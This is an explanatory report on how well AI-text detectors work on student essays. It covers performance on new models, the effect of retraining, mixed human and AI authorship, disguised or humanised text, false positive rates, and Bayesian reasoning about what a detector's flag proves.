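There appears to be no published test of how well detectors catch school essays written by Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5, OpenAI's GPT-6 models, Google's Gemini 4 models or Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. The newest model in Hao's essay experiment was GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. The closest evidence for the 2026 models comes from other kinds of writing.

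*IdeaLens* (2026) reports a test of ProseLens, a research detector, on about 250 short stories from each of four models. The detector was set to flag about 1% of human texts.

| Model | Caught by ProseLens | Caught by Pangram 4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.8% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 83.2% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.2% | 99.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.2% | 99.2% |

ProseLens detected almost all of the stories from one new model but missed more than four-fifths of those from another. Pangram 4 detected nearly all of the stories, possibly because its developer had already trained it on text from some of these models.

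Desai and colleagues also found that detectors were almost as accurate on newer fiction. They tested Pangram 4.1 and several chatbots on 200 stories that people had published or models had generated after the detectors' training ended. Accuracy was at most 3.4% lower than on older fiction. The AI stories included some by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. Emi, who co-wrote the paper, works for Pangram, so an independent test would be useful.

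These results are encouraging for schools that use an up-to-date commercial detector. However, a model has less freedom when arguing for or against a phone ban than when writing a story, so the patterns typical of its writing have fewer chances to appear in school essays. David's results show that the kind of writing can matter a lot, as Binoculars caught 81% of Claude 4 Sonnet's fiction but only 6% of its academic prose.

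### Retraining after each release

The usual response to a new model is to retrain the detector on its output. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) tests this approach on scientific abstracts. Nakajima and Mizuno took 4,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT and had 23 OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba models, released between June 2023 and August 2026, reduce each to its key points and write a new abstract from them. They then fine-tuned RoBERTa detectors on output from different selections of these models and set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of human abstracts.

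| Training data | Share of AI abstracts caught |
|---|---|
| The model being tested | 99.9% (median) |
| That model and the company's earlier ones | 99.3% (median) |
| Only the company's earlier models | At least 85% for 18 of 20 models, but 26.6% for GPT-5 and 3.8% for Meta's Muse-Glimmer |
| Only GPT-4, never updated | At most 0.6% for GPT-5 and later OpenAI models |

Retraining works once the developer has text from the new model, and that text is cheap. Clark and colleagues paid about $11 for the 630 essays they collected from nine large models. But the developer still has to retrain the detector, reset the threshold and test the result, and students can use the new model in the meantime. This delay would do little harm with most releases, but after GPT-5 or Muse-Glimmer, a detector that had not been updated would have missed most of the new model's abstracts.

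Training a detector on many models sometimes narrows the gap. *SnapJudge* (2026), which deals with mathematical writing, reports tests that left one of fifteen models out of the training data. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, leaving a model out reduced the share of its text that the detector caught by only four to seven percentage points. In Nakajima and Mizuno's tests, however, a detector trained on all 11 models released before GPT-5, from all three companies, still caught only 26.7% of GPT-5's abstracts.

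Schools get no warning when a detector stops working on a new model, because students whose AI essays get through have no reason to tell anyone, whereas falsely accused students often complain. The school sees fewer flags, as it would if fewer students were cheating.

Nakajima and Mizuno suggest comparing the new model's vocabulary with that of earlier ones. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of word frequencies are:

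JSD = ½ Σ p log₂(p ÷ m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q ÷ m)

Here p and q are a word's share of the text from each model, and m is the average of the two. The divergence is 0 if the word frequencies are identical and 1 if the models have no words in common. Suppose two models use only the words "shows" and "reveals". If one uses them equally often and the other uses "shows" 90% of the time, the divergence is about 0.15.

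The larger the divergence between two models, the worse detectors did when moved from one to the other (a rank correlation of −0.85). Older detectors' performance collapsed on GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer, the two models that diverged most from their companies' earlier ones. Measuring the divergence requires only a sample of the new model's writing, so a developer could do it on the day of release. The relationship has been shown only for past releases and may not hold as well for future ones.

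### What retraining can break

Developers can't simply replace old training data with new, because people still use older models. Detectors trained on any of the three GPT-5.6 models caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's abstracts.

Nakajima and Mizuno tried two ways of covering all 23 models. First, they ran 23 separate detectors and flagged an abstract if any of them did. This caught nearly all the AI abstracts but also flagged 11.9% of the human ones, because each detector wrongly flagged some that the others didn't. They also trained a single detector on all the models. It flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts but missed 34% of Muse-Glimmer's, even though its training data included some of that model's abstracts. A better compromise was to keep the 23 detectors and make their combined threshold stricter. This flagged about as few human abstracts as the single detector did, but still missed about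 one in six of Muse-Glimmer's.

A new version of a detector can also become worse at recognising human writing without its developers noticing. In *DACTYL*, Thorat and Caines (2025) trained ordinary classifiers and ranking models, like the one the Kaggle winners used, on the same data. The ordinary classifiers did slightly better on student essays from the paper's own collection, so a test on those essays alone would have favoured them. On unfamiliar student essays, the best ordinary classifier and the best ranking model both caught about 85% of the AI essays, but the classifier wrongly flagged 91% of the human essays, compared with 0.7% for the ranking model.

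Human writing changes too. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) simulated the effect by training detectors on human texts written no later than 2010 and testing them on texts from the following decade. As the texts got newer, the detectors wrongly flagged more of the human ones. Retraining on recent human writing would help, but it is hard to be certain that text written since ChatGPT's release is human. The problem may be smaller for large commercial detectors, as Pangram 3.3.2 seemed to work well on writing up to the present.

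However, that version of Pangram had trouble with text from some AI models. Nakajima and Mizuno sent it 400 AI abstracts from each model and 5,000 human ones. It wrongly flagged only one human abstract, but it labelled 6.5% of GPT-5's abstracts and 79.8% of Muse-Glimmer's as fully human. Pangram retired version 3.3.2 on 30 September 2026, soon after the test, so schools can no longer use it. The results don't show whether its replacement does better on Muse-Glimmer.

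Using a chatbot as the detector avoids some of this work, because AI companies already update their models for other reasons. Across 61 models, Desai and colleagues found a correlation of 0.94 between general ability and detection accuracy. A chatbot can also be cheaper, since checking 1,000 documents at standard prices costs $27 with GPT-6.1 Sol and $376 with Pangram 4.1. But an update can change a chatbot's verdicts, and the new version may not have been tested on student essays.

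## What can a detector say about an essay written partly by AI?

Most of the tests described so far divided essays into human-written and machine-written, but many students' essays are a mixture. A student may ask a chatbot for ideas and write every sentence herself. She may also have it correct her grammar, translate an essay she wrote in Spanish, or turn her rough notes into finished paragraphs. *EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) cites an OpenAI study of over a million ChatGPT conversations, in which about two-thirds of the messages about writing asked the program to change the user's own text, for example by editing or translating it, rather than write something new.

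A single score for the whole essay can't show which of these things happened, because a detector analyzes only the finished wording. If the student took only ideas from the chatbot, the wording is her own and the detector has nothing to find. If she had a machine translate her essay into English, the ideas are hers but nearly all the wording is the machine's, so a high score would be reasonable. A middling score could mean that a student heavily revised an AI draft, or the reverse.

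Schools may treat those two students very differently. Li, Sheng and colleagues use this argument in *Beyond the Final Actor* to support a detector with four classes, which separate who created a text from who edited it. Hao, the ETS researcher, believes no general method can reliably identify essays written partly by AI, with a partial exception for matching essays against a pool of AI answers to the same prompt.

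### Six kinds of joint authorship

In 2025, PAN, a yearly series of text forensics contests, tested how well programs could classify texts written partly by AI. *Overview of the “Voight-Kampff” Generative AI Authorship Verification Task* (Bevendorff, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a task in which 22 teams had to sort texts into six classes. The organisers supplied 288,918 texts for training and 72,661 for development, then tested the programs on another 140,756, with an emphasis on student essays and peer reviews. The table shows the winning program's results.

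| Class | Training texts | Test texts | Winner got right | Most common wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully human | 75,270 | 34,509 | 63% | Human, polished by AI (33%) |
| Human, polished by AI | 95,398 | 43,154 | 85% | AI, disguised by AI (6%) |
| AI, disguised by AI | 91,232 | 25,234 | 68% | Human, polished by AI (24%) |
| Started by a human, continued by AI | 10,740 | 22,802 | 74% | AI, disguised by AI (13%) |
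| Deeply mixed | 14,910 | 12,500 | 95% | Human, polished by AI (2%) |
| AI, edited by a human | 1,368 | 2,557 | 2% | Human, polished by AI (39%) |

The winner, a fine-tuned version of the open language model Qwen3, averaged 64% correct across the six classes, with an F1 score of 0.65. The organisers' baseline, a fine-tuned RoBERTa, got 48% right, and random guessing would get about 17%.

The winner labelled 37% of the fully human texts as involving some AI (the total of the wrong labels in the first row), which is the most worrying result for schools. In a school that bans all AI use, these labels would be false accusations. The entry that did best on human texts still mislabelled 12% of them. The ranking gave every class equal weight, so entrants had no particular reason to avoid this kind of mistake.

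The winner also labelled about a quarter of the disguised AI texts as human writing that AI had polished. A student who had a chatbot write an essay and then disguise it could therefore look like one who had only asked for help with style.

No entry recognised more than 10% of the AI texts that people had edited, partly because such texts made up less than 0.5% of the training data. Bevendorff and colleagues also think that human edits often hide a text's machine origin.

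Deeply mixed texts, in which human and AI passages alternate, were the easiest to recognise. That result may overstate the programs' ability, because all the test texts in this class came from a single collection of essays and news, and a program could do well just by recognising the collection.

Accuracy also varied with the kind of writing. The winner classified 81% of the texts correctly in a collection based on essays by university students, most of them in Asia. It got only 40% right in a collection of the organisers' own emails, reports and other everyday writing, which they had polished with GPT-4o and then edited again for actual use. No entry reached 48% on this second collection, which had only 1,115 texts but came closest to the way people mix their own writing with a chatbot's.

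Text written entirely by AI was much easier to detect. PAN's other task in 2025 asked only whether a person or a machine had written each text, and the same entrant won it with a larger version of Qwen3. That program wrongly flagged 0.6% of human texts and missed 1.8% of AI texts, averaged over the parts of the test.

Marchitan, Creanga and Dinu (2025), from the University of Bucharest, report similar results in *Unibuc*. For plain AI text, they had F1 scores of about 0.99 on the development data, and their entry scored 0.905 in the final test. On mixed authorship they scored 0.43. The development data for that task included a collection of essays and peer reviews that was missing from the training data. In that collection, their program misclassified 97% of the texts that a person had started and an AI had continued, often as human texts that AI had polished.

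### Reworded essays

Rewording an AI essay changes the patterns that a detector looks for. In an early test on school essays, Peng, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Hidding the Ghostwriters*, built a dataset called AIG-ASAP from ASAP, a collection of essays by American high-school students on eight essay prompts. They had ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Vicuna, a small open model, produce essays in three ways:

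- **Instruction:** the model received only the essay prompt.
- **Refinement:** the model polished a student's finished essay.
- **Continuation:** the model carried on from a student's opening.

The best detector, a RoBERTa classifier, caught about 90% or more of each kind of AI essay, but it also wrongly flagged about a tenth of the students' own essays. After light automatic rewording of the AI essays, it caught only 50% to 60% of them in many cases. Peng and colleagues compare this to random guessing, which slightly understates its accuracy, since it still flagged about half of the AI essays and only a tenth of the human ones. Even so, no school could rely on it to catch cheating.

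Further training on similar examples helped the RoBERTa classifier catch more of the student essays that ChatGPT had rewritten in full, raising the share from 72% to 83%. It helped less with lightly reworded ChatGPT essays, where the share rose from 57% to 62%. All the models and detectors in this experiment date from 2023 or earlier, so the figures may not apply to current ones.

The 2025 PAN winner was harder to fool. Its developer had disguised part of the training data, and six of the seven disguises the organisers applied to AI texts did not affect the program. But it missed 42% of the texts that had gone through an automatic paraphraser. That figure probably overstates the danger, because the paraphraser damaged many texts and turned some into gibberish that no student would hand in. Many other entries did worse against the other disguises. Several of these disguises worked better against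 the ten best entries than against entries overall, which suggests that some of the top programs had adapted too closely to ordinary AI text.

Outside teams also sent in ten sets of disguised AI texts. On average, the detectors misclassified 8% of the easiest set and 63% of the hardest. They misclassified about 15% of the human texts used for comparison, and all of those errors came from two documents, an introduction to language models and an extract from the Maastricht Treaty of 1992.

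Routine AI editing seems to do little to hide AI writing from a detector designed to account for editing. EditLens, Thai and colleagues' detector, scores texts from 0 to 1 by how much AI has changed or written them. When they had language models edit 412 AI-written texts, the average score fell by only 0.05. The same kind of editing raised the scores of human texts by an average of 0.38.

Human editing had a larger effect. Thai and colleagues also scored AI answers before and after expert editing. The score fell for 89% of the answers, by an average of 0.33. This makes sense, since less of the wording was now AI-generated. But a student who reworks an AI draft can therefore end up with the same score as one who has a chatbot rework her own draft.

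### Marking the AI-written passages

A detector might be more useful if it showed which parts of an essay AI had written. Thai and colleagues point out that this is possible only for some mixed essays. It works when a student writes one paragraph and a chatbot writes the next, because each sentence has one author. But if a chatbot paraphrases the student's paragraph, every sentence contains the student's ideas in the chatbot's words, so it doesn't make sense to label each one "human" or "AI".

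The simplest case is an essay that switches once from human to AI writing. Ram Mohan Rao Kadiyala of the University of Maryland worked on finding that point in student essays and peer reviews, in a paper that the HackerNoon user textgeneration (2026) reposted as *Inside the Dataset Powering the Next Generation of AI Text Detection*. The texts averaged 248 words. A baseline program missed the switch by an average of 3.5 words when the texts came from familiar sources and language models, and by 21.5 words, or roughly a sentence, when they came from new ones. Even the larger error could be small enough to direct a teacher to the right paragraph. But the program only had to find one switch, and a student might alternate between her own sentences and a chatbot's.

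AI-written passages are much harder to identify when a person and an AI take turns writing. Bevendorff and colleagues included texts from CoAuthor, a collection of 1,447 writing sessions in which people could accept, reject or change sentences suggested by GPT-3. Earlier research on these texts found that authorship often switched between person and AI from one sentence to the next, that people edited the sentences they accepted, and that short passages gave detectors too little evidence of style.

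Bao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *MixDetect*, try to mark AI editing word by word. To train their detector, they compared human texts with AI-edited versions of them. A word that the AI had kept counted as unedited. A word that it had added got the highest intensity, 1, and a replacement got a figure between 0 and 1 depending on how far it differed in meaning from the original. The finished detector estimates these values from the edited text alone. It then combines them into an overall score:

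overall editing = share of words edited × average intensity of the edits

Suppose an AI slightly changes 60% of the words in one essay, with an average intensity of 0.2, and rewrites 15% of another, with an average intensity of 0.8. Both essays have an overall score of 0.12. The first student may have asked for a light polish throughout, while the second may have had a paragraph replaced. Separate figures for extent and intensity would show the difference.

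The detector's AUC for individual words was 0.885, so highlighting a single word doesn't prove that AI wrote it, though a long run of highlighted words would be better evidence. The detector also can't show what the AI deleted.

The detector did distinguish AI editing from ordinary revision. Bao and colleagues tested it on 86 argumentative texts that people had revised themselves. The average score was 0.011 both before and after the revision, compared with 0.594 for AI-edited versions. Even so, they warn against using the detector as the only basis for deciding whether a student committed academic misconduct.

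### Essays polished by a grammar tool

Students have used spelling and grammar checkers for decades, but tools such as Grammarly now also use language models to rewrite text. A student who says she only used Grammarly may have corrected her commas or had whole paragraphs rewritten.

Detectors often flag essays polished with AI as AI-written. In *Almost AI, Almost Human*, Saha and Feizi (2025) tested twelve detectors on about 14,700 samples with different amounts of AI polishing. They found that the detectors frequently flagged even minimally polished writing and had trouble telling light polishing from heavy. *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025) warns of the same risk for Arabic writing.

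For their refined essays, Peng and colleagues had ChatGPT polish whole essays that students had written. The best detector flagged about 90% of the polished versions. These were labelled as AI essays in the dataset, so the flags raised the detector's accuracy. In a school that lets students use AI for polishing, the same flags would be false accusations.

The effect of AI editing on a detector's result depends on what the student asks for. Thai and colleagues applied nine of Grammarly's ready-made commands to 197 human texts. EditLens rated "Fix any mistakes" as the lightest edit, and "Summarize this" and "Make it more detailed" as the heaviest. "Fix any mistakes" also barely changed the output of Bao and colleagues' detector. "Make it more detailed" mainly increased the share of words it marked as edited, while "Paraphrase it" mainly increased its estimate of how intense the edits were.

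The result also depends on the type of detector. In *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, Shan, Lee and Hao (2026) used three open language models to produce over 270,000 edited versions of human texts. (This is Sophie Hao of Boston University, not the ETS researcher.) Their simple classifier, trained on 14 features of style such as variety of vocabulary, had an AUC of 0.98 for telling edited texts from fully AI-written ones but only 0.80 for telling them from human ones. A version of EditLens was worse at the first task, with an AUC of 0.85, and better at the second, with 0.97. A detector that measures style may therefore classify an AI-edited essay as human, while one trained on edited text may detect the editing. The texts came from Wikipedia, Reddit and similar sources, so the results could be different for school essays.

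Editing can change a detector's result even when a person does it. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, compared 135,389 manuscripts before and after professional editing. For manuscripts from before ChatGPT, editing lowered one classifier's false positive rate from about 17% to 8%, but raised the rate for Fast-DetectGPT, which measures how predictable a text is, from about 25% to 32%. The editing company allowed its editors to use AI only to check for mechanical errors, so AI rewriting is unlikely to explain the changes.

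Whether a detector is wrong to flag an essay polished with AI depends on the school's rules. If a student only had AI fix her commas, the flag is correct at a school that bans all use of AI, but a false positive at one that allows AI proofreading. Published false positive rates usually come from texts written without any AI, so they don't measure how often a detector will flag permitted proofreading.

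EditLens lets users choose how much AI editing to accept. With a threshold of 0.039, it was 94% accurate at separating untouched human texts from AI-edited and AI-written ones. With a threshold of 0.96, it was 96% accurate at separating fully AI-written texts from human and AI-edited ones. Pangram's ordinary detector was 81% and 92% accurate on the same tasks. It gave nearly every text a score close to 0 or 1, which left little room for a threshold in between. Thai and Emi work for Pangram, and their test texts came from the same process as EditLens's training data, so these results probably show it at its best. EditLens's F1 score for sorting texts into human, AI-edited and AI-written fell from 0.90 to 0.87 on emails, a kind of writing it had not been trained on, and to 0.85 on texts from a new language model.

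A school can't enforce a rule about the purpose of AI editing by setting a threshold for the amount. For example, it might allow students to use AI to correct grammar but not to improve an argument. A student who followed that rule could still get a higher score for AI editing than one who broke it, because correcting a weak writer's grammar could mean changing words in every sentence, while a chatbot could repair an argument by adding a single sentence.

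## How often do detectors used in schools get it wrong, and what does a flag prove?

The makers of the main commercial detectors say their products rarely mistake human writing for AI. In Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* (2026), Turnitin's vice-president of AI, Josh Johnston, says the company tests its detector to "keep false positives under 1 per cent" and accepts that it will miss some AI writing as a result. GPTZero and Pangram also advertise false positive rates below 1%, as Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) note in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*.

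A false positive rate "below 1%" covers a wide range. A school district that checks 20,000 honest essays a year would wrongly flag 200 of them at a rate of 1%, but only two at 0.01%. The companies' claimed rates also come from their own tests, so schools need results from independent tests, especially on student writing.

### The University of Chicago test

In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) of the University of Chicago, who declare no financial interest in the results, collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020. For each one, they had four language models (GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) write a passage of similar length on the same topic. They then ran everything through Pangram, GPTZero, OriginalityAI and an open RoBERTa classifier that OpenAI had trained on the output of GPT-2, a much older model. With the threshold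 at the midpoint of each detector's scale, the results were:

| Detector | Human passages wrongly flagged | AI passages missed, lowest to highest of the four models |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 1.3% to 2.7% |
| OriginalityAI | 0.1% | 2.7% to 37.3% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3% to 2.9% |
| RoBERTa | 95% | 0.5% to 1.8% |

RoBERTa missed very few AI passages because it flagged nearly everything. OriginalityAI almost never flagged a human passage, but it missed more than a third of the passages by Claude Opus 4.

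None of the six kinds of writing in the test was the student essay. Half of the human passages were extracts from novels, averaging nearly 1,000 words, and the rest were news articles, blog posts, résumés and reviews of restaurants and Amazon products. The overall rates therefore depend heavily on long passages of published fiction. The breakdown by genre is more useful to a school because it shows what happens with shorter texts:

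| Kind of text | Average length (words) | Pangram | OriginalityAI | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 80 | 0.5% | 1.7% | 2.4% |
| Restaurant reviews | 133 | 0.8% | 2.2% | 1.0% |
| Blog posts | 199 | 0% | 0% | 0.5% |
| News articles | 460 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| Résumés | 790 | 0% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Novel extracts | 967 | 0% | 0.3% | 0.5% |

These are false positive rates at a different set of thresholds. For each detector and genre, Jabarian and Imas chose the threshold with the largest gap between the share of AI passages caught and the share of human passages wrongly flagged. This method treats missing AI passages and wrongly flagging human ones as equally bad, which a school would not. It also sets the threshold using the same passages used to test the detector, and a school can't do that with essays whose authorship it doesn't know.

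On passages under 50 words, Pangram wrongly flagged up to 2.5% of human texts, depending on the genre, and GPTZero up to 3.3%. OriginalityAI returned no score for some of these passages. Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, acknowledges in NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026) that the detector can make mistakes, particularly with little text. Detectors are therefore least reliable on work as short as a two-sentence homework answer.

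### Setting a limit on false flags

Like Hans and colleagues, Jabarian and Imas compared detectors at a fixed limit on false positives. They call this limit a policy cap and leave each institution to choose its own. With a cap of 0.5%, Pangram missed at most 0.4% of any model's passages, OriginalityAI missed between 0.8% and 23%, and GPTZero missed every passage.

GPTZero failed this test because the human passages it wrongly flagged, about 14 in all, had scores near the top of the scale. Its false positive rate was 0.7% whether the threshold was 0.1 or 0.9. No threshold could clear those passages and still catch the AI ones, so a teacher using that version could not have protected honest students by acting only on very high scores.

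GPTZero's separate labels of low, medium or high confidence seem more useful, given the results on admissions essays described earlier.

### What zero errors can show

A detector that makes no mistakes in a test can still have a false positive rate above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of no false flags on n independent human texts is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ n, so a test with no false flags rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 3 ÷ n.

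Pangram wrongly flagged none of 1,992 passages, so its false-positive rate on such texts could be as high as about 0.15%. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports that neither Pangram nor GPTZero wrongly flagged any of 200 human texts, including news articles and Reddit posts, so the rate could be as high as 1.5%. Karr and colleagues ran both detectors on 306 abstracts of academic papers from 2013 to 2015 and also found no false flags, which puts the upper limit at about 1%. These limits apply only to texts like those tested.

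The research group Epoch AI tested the detector versions available in June 2026 on 495 human passages of about 500 words. Pangram and GPTZero again flagged none. OriginalityAI flagged 19, including 16 of the 165 fiction passages, although it had flagged hardly any novel extracts in the Chicago test. Both the detector version and the fiction were different this time, so either could explain the change. The passages came from only 99 authors, with five passages each. Epoch AI points out that passages by the same author are not fully independent, so the absence of false flags from Pangram and GPTZero is weaker evidence than it would be with 495 separate authors.

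*Testing of detection tools for AI-generated text* (Weber-Wulff, Anohina-Naumeca and colleagues, 2023), which examined 14 tools, still comes up in arguments about detectors. Jabarian and Imas consider it out of date because the tools relied on antiquated techniques. It is useful as a record of the first generation of detectors, but not for judging current ones. According to the University of Kentucky, newer results also go out of date, often in much less than a semester.

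### How many disguised essays get through

How often detectors miss AI writing depends heavily on how hard a student tries to avoid detection. Epoch AI gave Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro simple instructions such as "Write a short story about a lost dog", and Pangram, GPTZero and OriginalityAI missed almost none of the results. It then showed each model five passages by a particular author and asked for a new piece in the same style. Pangram missed 10% of these imitations, GPTZero 11% and OriginalityAI 18%. With scientific writing, each detector missed about a quarter or slightly more. A student could have a chatbot imitate her own style by giving it five of her old essays.

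Students can also buy "humanizers", programs that reword AI text to get it past detectors. Jabarian and Imas tested one called StealthGPT. Pangram missed no more than 5% of the reworded passages from any model in any genre, while GPTZero missed between 26% and 77%. Karr and colleagues used another humanizer, Undetectable AI, on abstracts that Gemini 3 Flash had written or rewritten. Both detectors they tested, including a newer version of Pangram, missed more than 96% of the disguised abstracts. So a detector may catch most text from one humanizer and miss almost all text from another. Karr and colleagues didn't check whether the disguised abstracts still made sense, and a teacher might notice if an essay didn't.

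### Can people do better?

Some people are very good at recognising AI writing, but most are not. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) compared people with detectors in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*. They used 150 articles from American newspapers and magazines and had language models write 150 more with the same titles. For some of the AI articles, they also paraphrased the text or instructed the model to make it sound more human.

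The researchers first tested four people who either didn't use language models or used them only for tasks other than writing. These people caught 57% of the AI articles but also labelled 52% of the human ones as AI. They still rated their certainty at 4 out of 5 on average. They tended to treat any unusual word or neutral tone as a sign of AI.

Five other readers regularly used language models for writing and editing. The researchers took a majority vote of these five on each article. The vote missed one of the 150 AI articles and wrongly flagged none of the human ones. The detectors did less well overall:

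| | AI articles caught, ordinary GPT-4o text | AI articles caught, humanised o1-pro text | Human articles wrongly flagged, all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote of five experienced readers | 100% | 100% | 0 of 150 |
| Pangram | 100% | 90% | 3 of 150 |
| GPTZero | 100% | 47% | 1 of 150 |
| Binoculars, strict threshold | 97% | 0% | 0 of 150 |

Pangram's three mistakes give it a false positive rate of 2%, well above the rates in the other tests. With so few errors, the true rate for such articles could be anywhere from about 0.4% to 6%.

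A school couldn't easily copy the readers' success, because it depended on combining five people's votes. Individually, the readers wrongly flagged between 1% and 12% of the human-written articles. One of them caught only 17% of the articles by o1-pro, an OpenAI reasoning model, and none of the humanised ones. The readers were also judging professional journalism rather than student essays. Each charged $2 an article, so five opinions on an essay would cost $10 at that rate.

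Education professionals have done worse on student writing. The English instructors in the ArguGPT experiment were right about two-thirds of the time. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, five admissions officers each rated up to 100 essays on how likely they were to be AI-written, and their ratings had an AUC of 0.70. The ratings were scored against GPTZero's labels, so the AUC measures how well the officers agreed with the detector, and some disagreements could have been GPTZero's mistakes.

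### What outsiders have found on student writing

The admissions study also provides some of the best evidence on false positives in student writing. It covers nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's programme in public policy, each with five essays of 250 to 500 words. Applicants in 2020 and 2021 could not have used ChatGPT, and those in 2022 had one day between its release and the deadline. The table shows the range over those three years.

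| Verdicts counted as a flag | Essays wrongly flagged | Applicants with at least one false flag |
|---|---|---|
| GPTZero, "AI" with high confidence | 0.1% to 0.3% | 0.5% to 1.4% |
| GPTZero, "AI" or "mixed", any confidence | 1.0% to 1.6% | 4.7% to 6.8% |
| Pangram, "AI" | 0.0% to 0.1% | 0.2% to 0.5% |
| Pangram, "AI" or "mixed" | 1.4% to 2.8% | 6.3% to 11.9% |

These results support the companies' claims of false-flag rates below 1% per essay for firm verdicts, but they don't support treating "mixed" as evidence of AI use. Doing so with Pangram's results would have put nearly one in eight applicants under suspicion in 2022. There was no evidence that false flags were more common among international applicants or those who had taken the TOEFL or IELTS English exams.

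The researchers found that material around an essay can also affect the result. Removing headers, essay prompts and formatting marks before running the detectors changed the verdict on 1,015 essays across all six years, 865 of them from AI to something else. Some of those 865 may really have been AI-written, but a teacher should still paste in only the student's own text.

The applicants were adults competing for places on a selective course, so their essays may differ from a 14-year-old's homework. The evidence on ordinary coursework is less reassuring. *Trusting AI to detect AI?* (2026) evaluated 13 detectors on more than 280,000 real samples of university coursework, theses and computer code. They performed acceptably on long theses but failed systematically on short coursework and code. The study concludes that current detectors aren't good enough for high-stakes assessment. However,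 it tested both open-source and commercial detectors, and the weaker ones may account for much of the failure.

The same study found a bias against science and engineering students, which it attributes to formulaic technical writing. Karr and colleagues found the opposite pattern in published abstracts from 2023 to 2025, where Pangram flagged 27% in theology and 2% in chemistry. However, some of those writers may have used AI. Neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any abstract from 2013 to 2015, so the gap is only weak evidence of bias against theologians.

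There is less independent evidence on Turnitin. Times Higher Education reports that Lucky Atamhenwan of Central Queensland University ran 81 essays through it, some human, some AI-written and some mixed. Turnitin flagged none of the wholly human essays. Its estimates of how much AI had written were less reliable. They were often too high when AI had written 15% to 40% of an essay and consistently too low when it had written 70% or more. The test was too small to confirm a false positive rate below 1%, which would take about 300 human essays with no false flags.

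### What a single flag proves

A 1% false positive rate means that an honest essay has a 1% chance of being flagged. It doesn't mean that a flagged student has a 1% chance of being innocent. The second figure also depends on how many students used AI, and Bayes' rule shows how to calculate it. The chance that a flagged essay is AI-written is:

share of AI essays × catch rate ÷ (share of AI essays × catch rate + share of honest essays × false positive rate)

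Suppose students hand in 1,000 essays, 100 of them written by AI, and a detector flags 90 of those 100. If its false positive rate is 1%, it also flags nine of the 900 essays that students wrote themselves, so nine of its 99 flags, or one in eleven, are wrong. If the rate is 5%, it flags 45 of those 900 essays, and 45 of its 135 flags, or one in three, are wrong.

When fewer students use AI, a detector produces fewer correct flags but slightly more false ones. The table shows the share of flags that are correct, still assuming that the detector catches 90% of AI essays.

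| AI essays among 1,000 | False positive rate 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 99.9% | 99% | 95% |
| 100 | 99% | 91% | 67% |
| 20 | 95% | 65% | 27% |
| 10 | 90% | 48% | 15% |

In the last row, a detector with a false positive rate of only 1% is wrong about more than half of the students it flags. The catch rate matters much less. If the detector caught only 60% of the AI essays in the original example, 87% of its flags would still be correct.

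Schools rarely know how many of their students use AI, but they know how many essays the detector flags. The share of flags that are false can't be higher than the false positive rate divided by the share of all essays flagged. For a detector with a 1% false positive rate, up to half of the flags could be false if it flags 2% of a school's essays, but at most one in 20 could be false if it flags 20%.

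In the 2025 admissions cycle, GPTZero flagged 29% of essays as AI with high confidence. It had wrongly flagged no more than 0.3% of essays in any year before ChatGPT became widely available. If that rate still held, at most about one flag in a hundred was false. A flag is strong evidence in such a group, but the same flag would be much weaker evidence in a school where hardly anyone uses AI.

The calculation can also start from what a teacher already knows about a student. In terms of odds, Bayes' rule is:

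odds after the flag = odds before the flag × catch rate ÷ false positive rate

If a detector catches 90% of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 1% of human-written ones, a flag multiplies the odds that the student used AI by 90. If the teacher put those odds at 1 to 9 before the flag, they become 10 to 1. If the student has written equally good essays under supervision and the teacher starts at 1 to 999, the odds after the flag are still about 11 to 1 that the student didn't use AI.

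The confidence figure on a detector's report can't replace this calculation, because it doesn't account for how common AI use is in a particular class. Even a high figure can be badly wrong. NPR reports that in late 2022 one detector was 98.7% confident that AI had written a passage from a 2019 book by the science blogger Janelle Shane. Detectors have improved since then. The mistake may also have happened because language models had seen the book in training, which makes famous texts look machine-made too. A student's new essay wouldn't be misjudged for that reason.

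Even a correct flag doesn't prove that a student broke a rule, since some schools allow AI polishing. Karr and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash improve the prose of the 306 older abstracts. Pangram, which had flagged none of the originals, flagged 64% of the new versions, and GPTZero flagged 38%. But the instruction asked for more than corrected grammar, so not every school would allow that kind of help.

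### Forty essays by one student

A student who hands in ten essays a year for four years goes through the detector 40 times. If she writes them all herself and each has an independent 1% chance of a false flag, the chance of at least one is:

1 − 0.99⁴⁰ = 0.33

So about a third of honest students would get at least one false flag. That share is about 4% at a false positive rate of 0.1%, and 87% at a rate of 5%.

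However, the errors may not be independent. A student's vocabulary, sentence length and way of organising an argument carry over from one essay to the next, so if one of her essays resembles AI writing, the others may too. In an extreme case, a detector with a 1% false positive rate might flag all 40 essays by one honest student in a hundred and none by the others.

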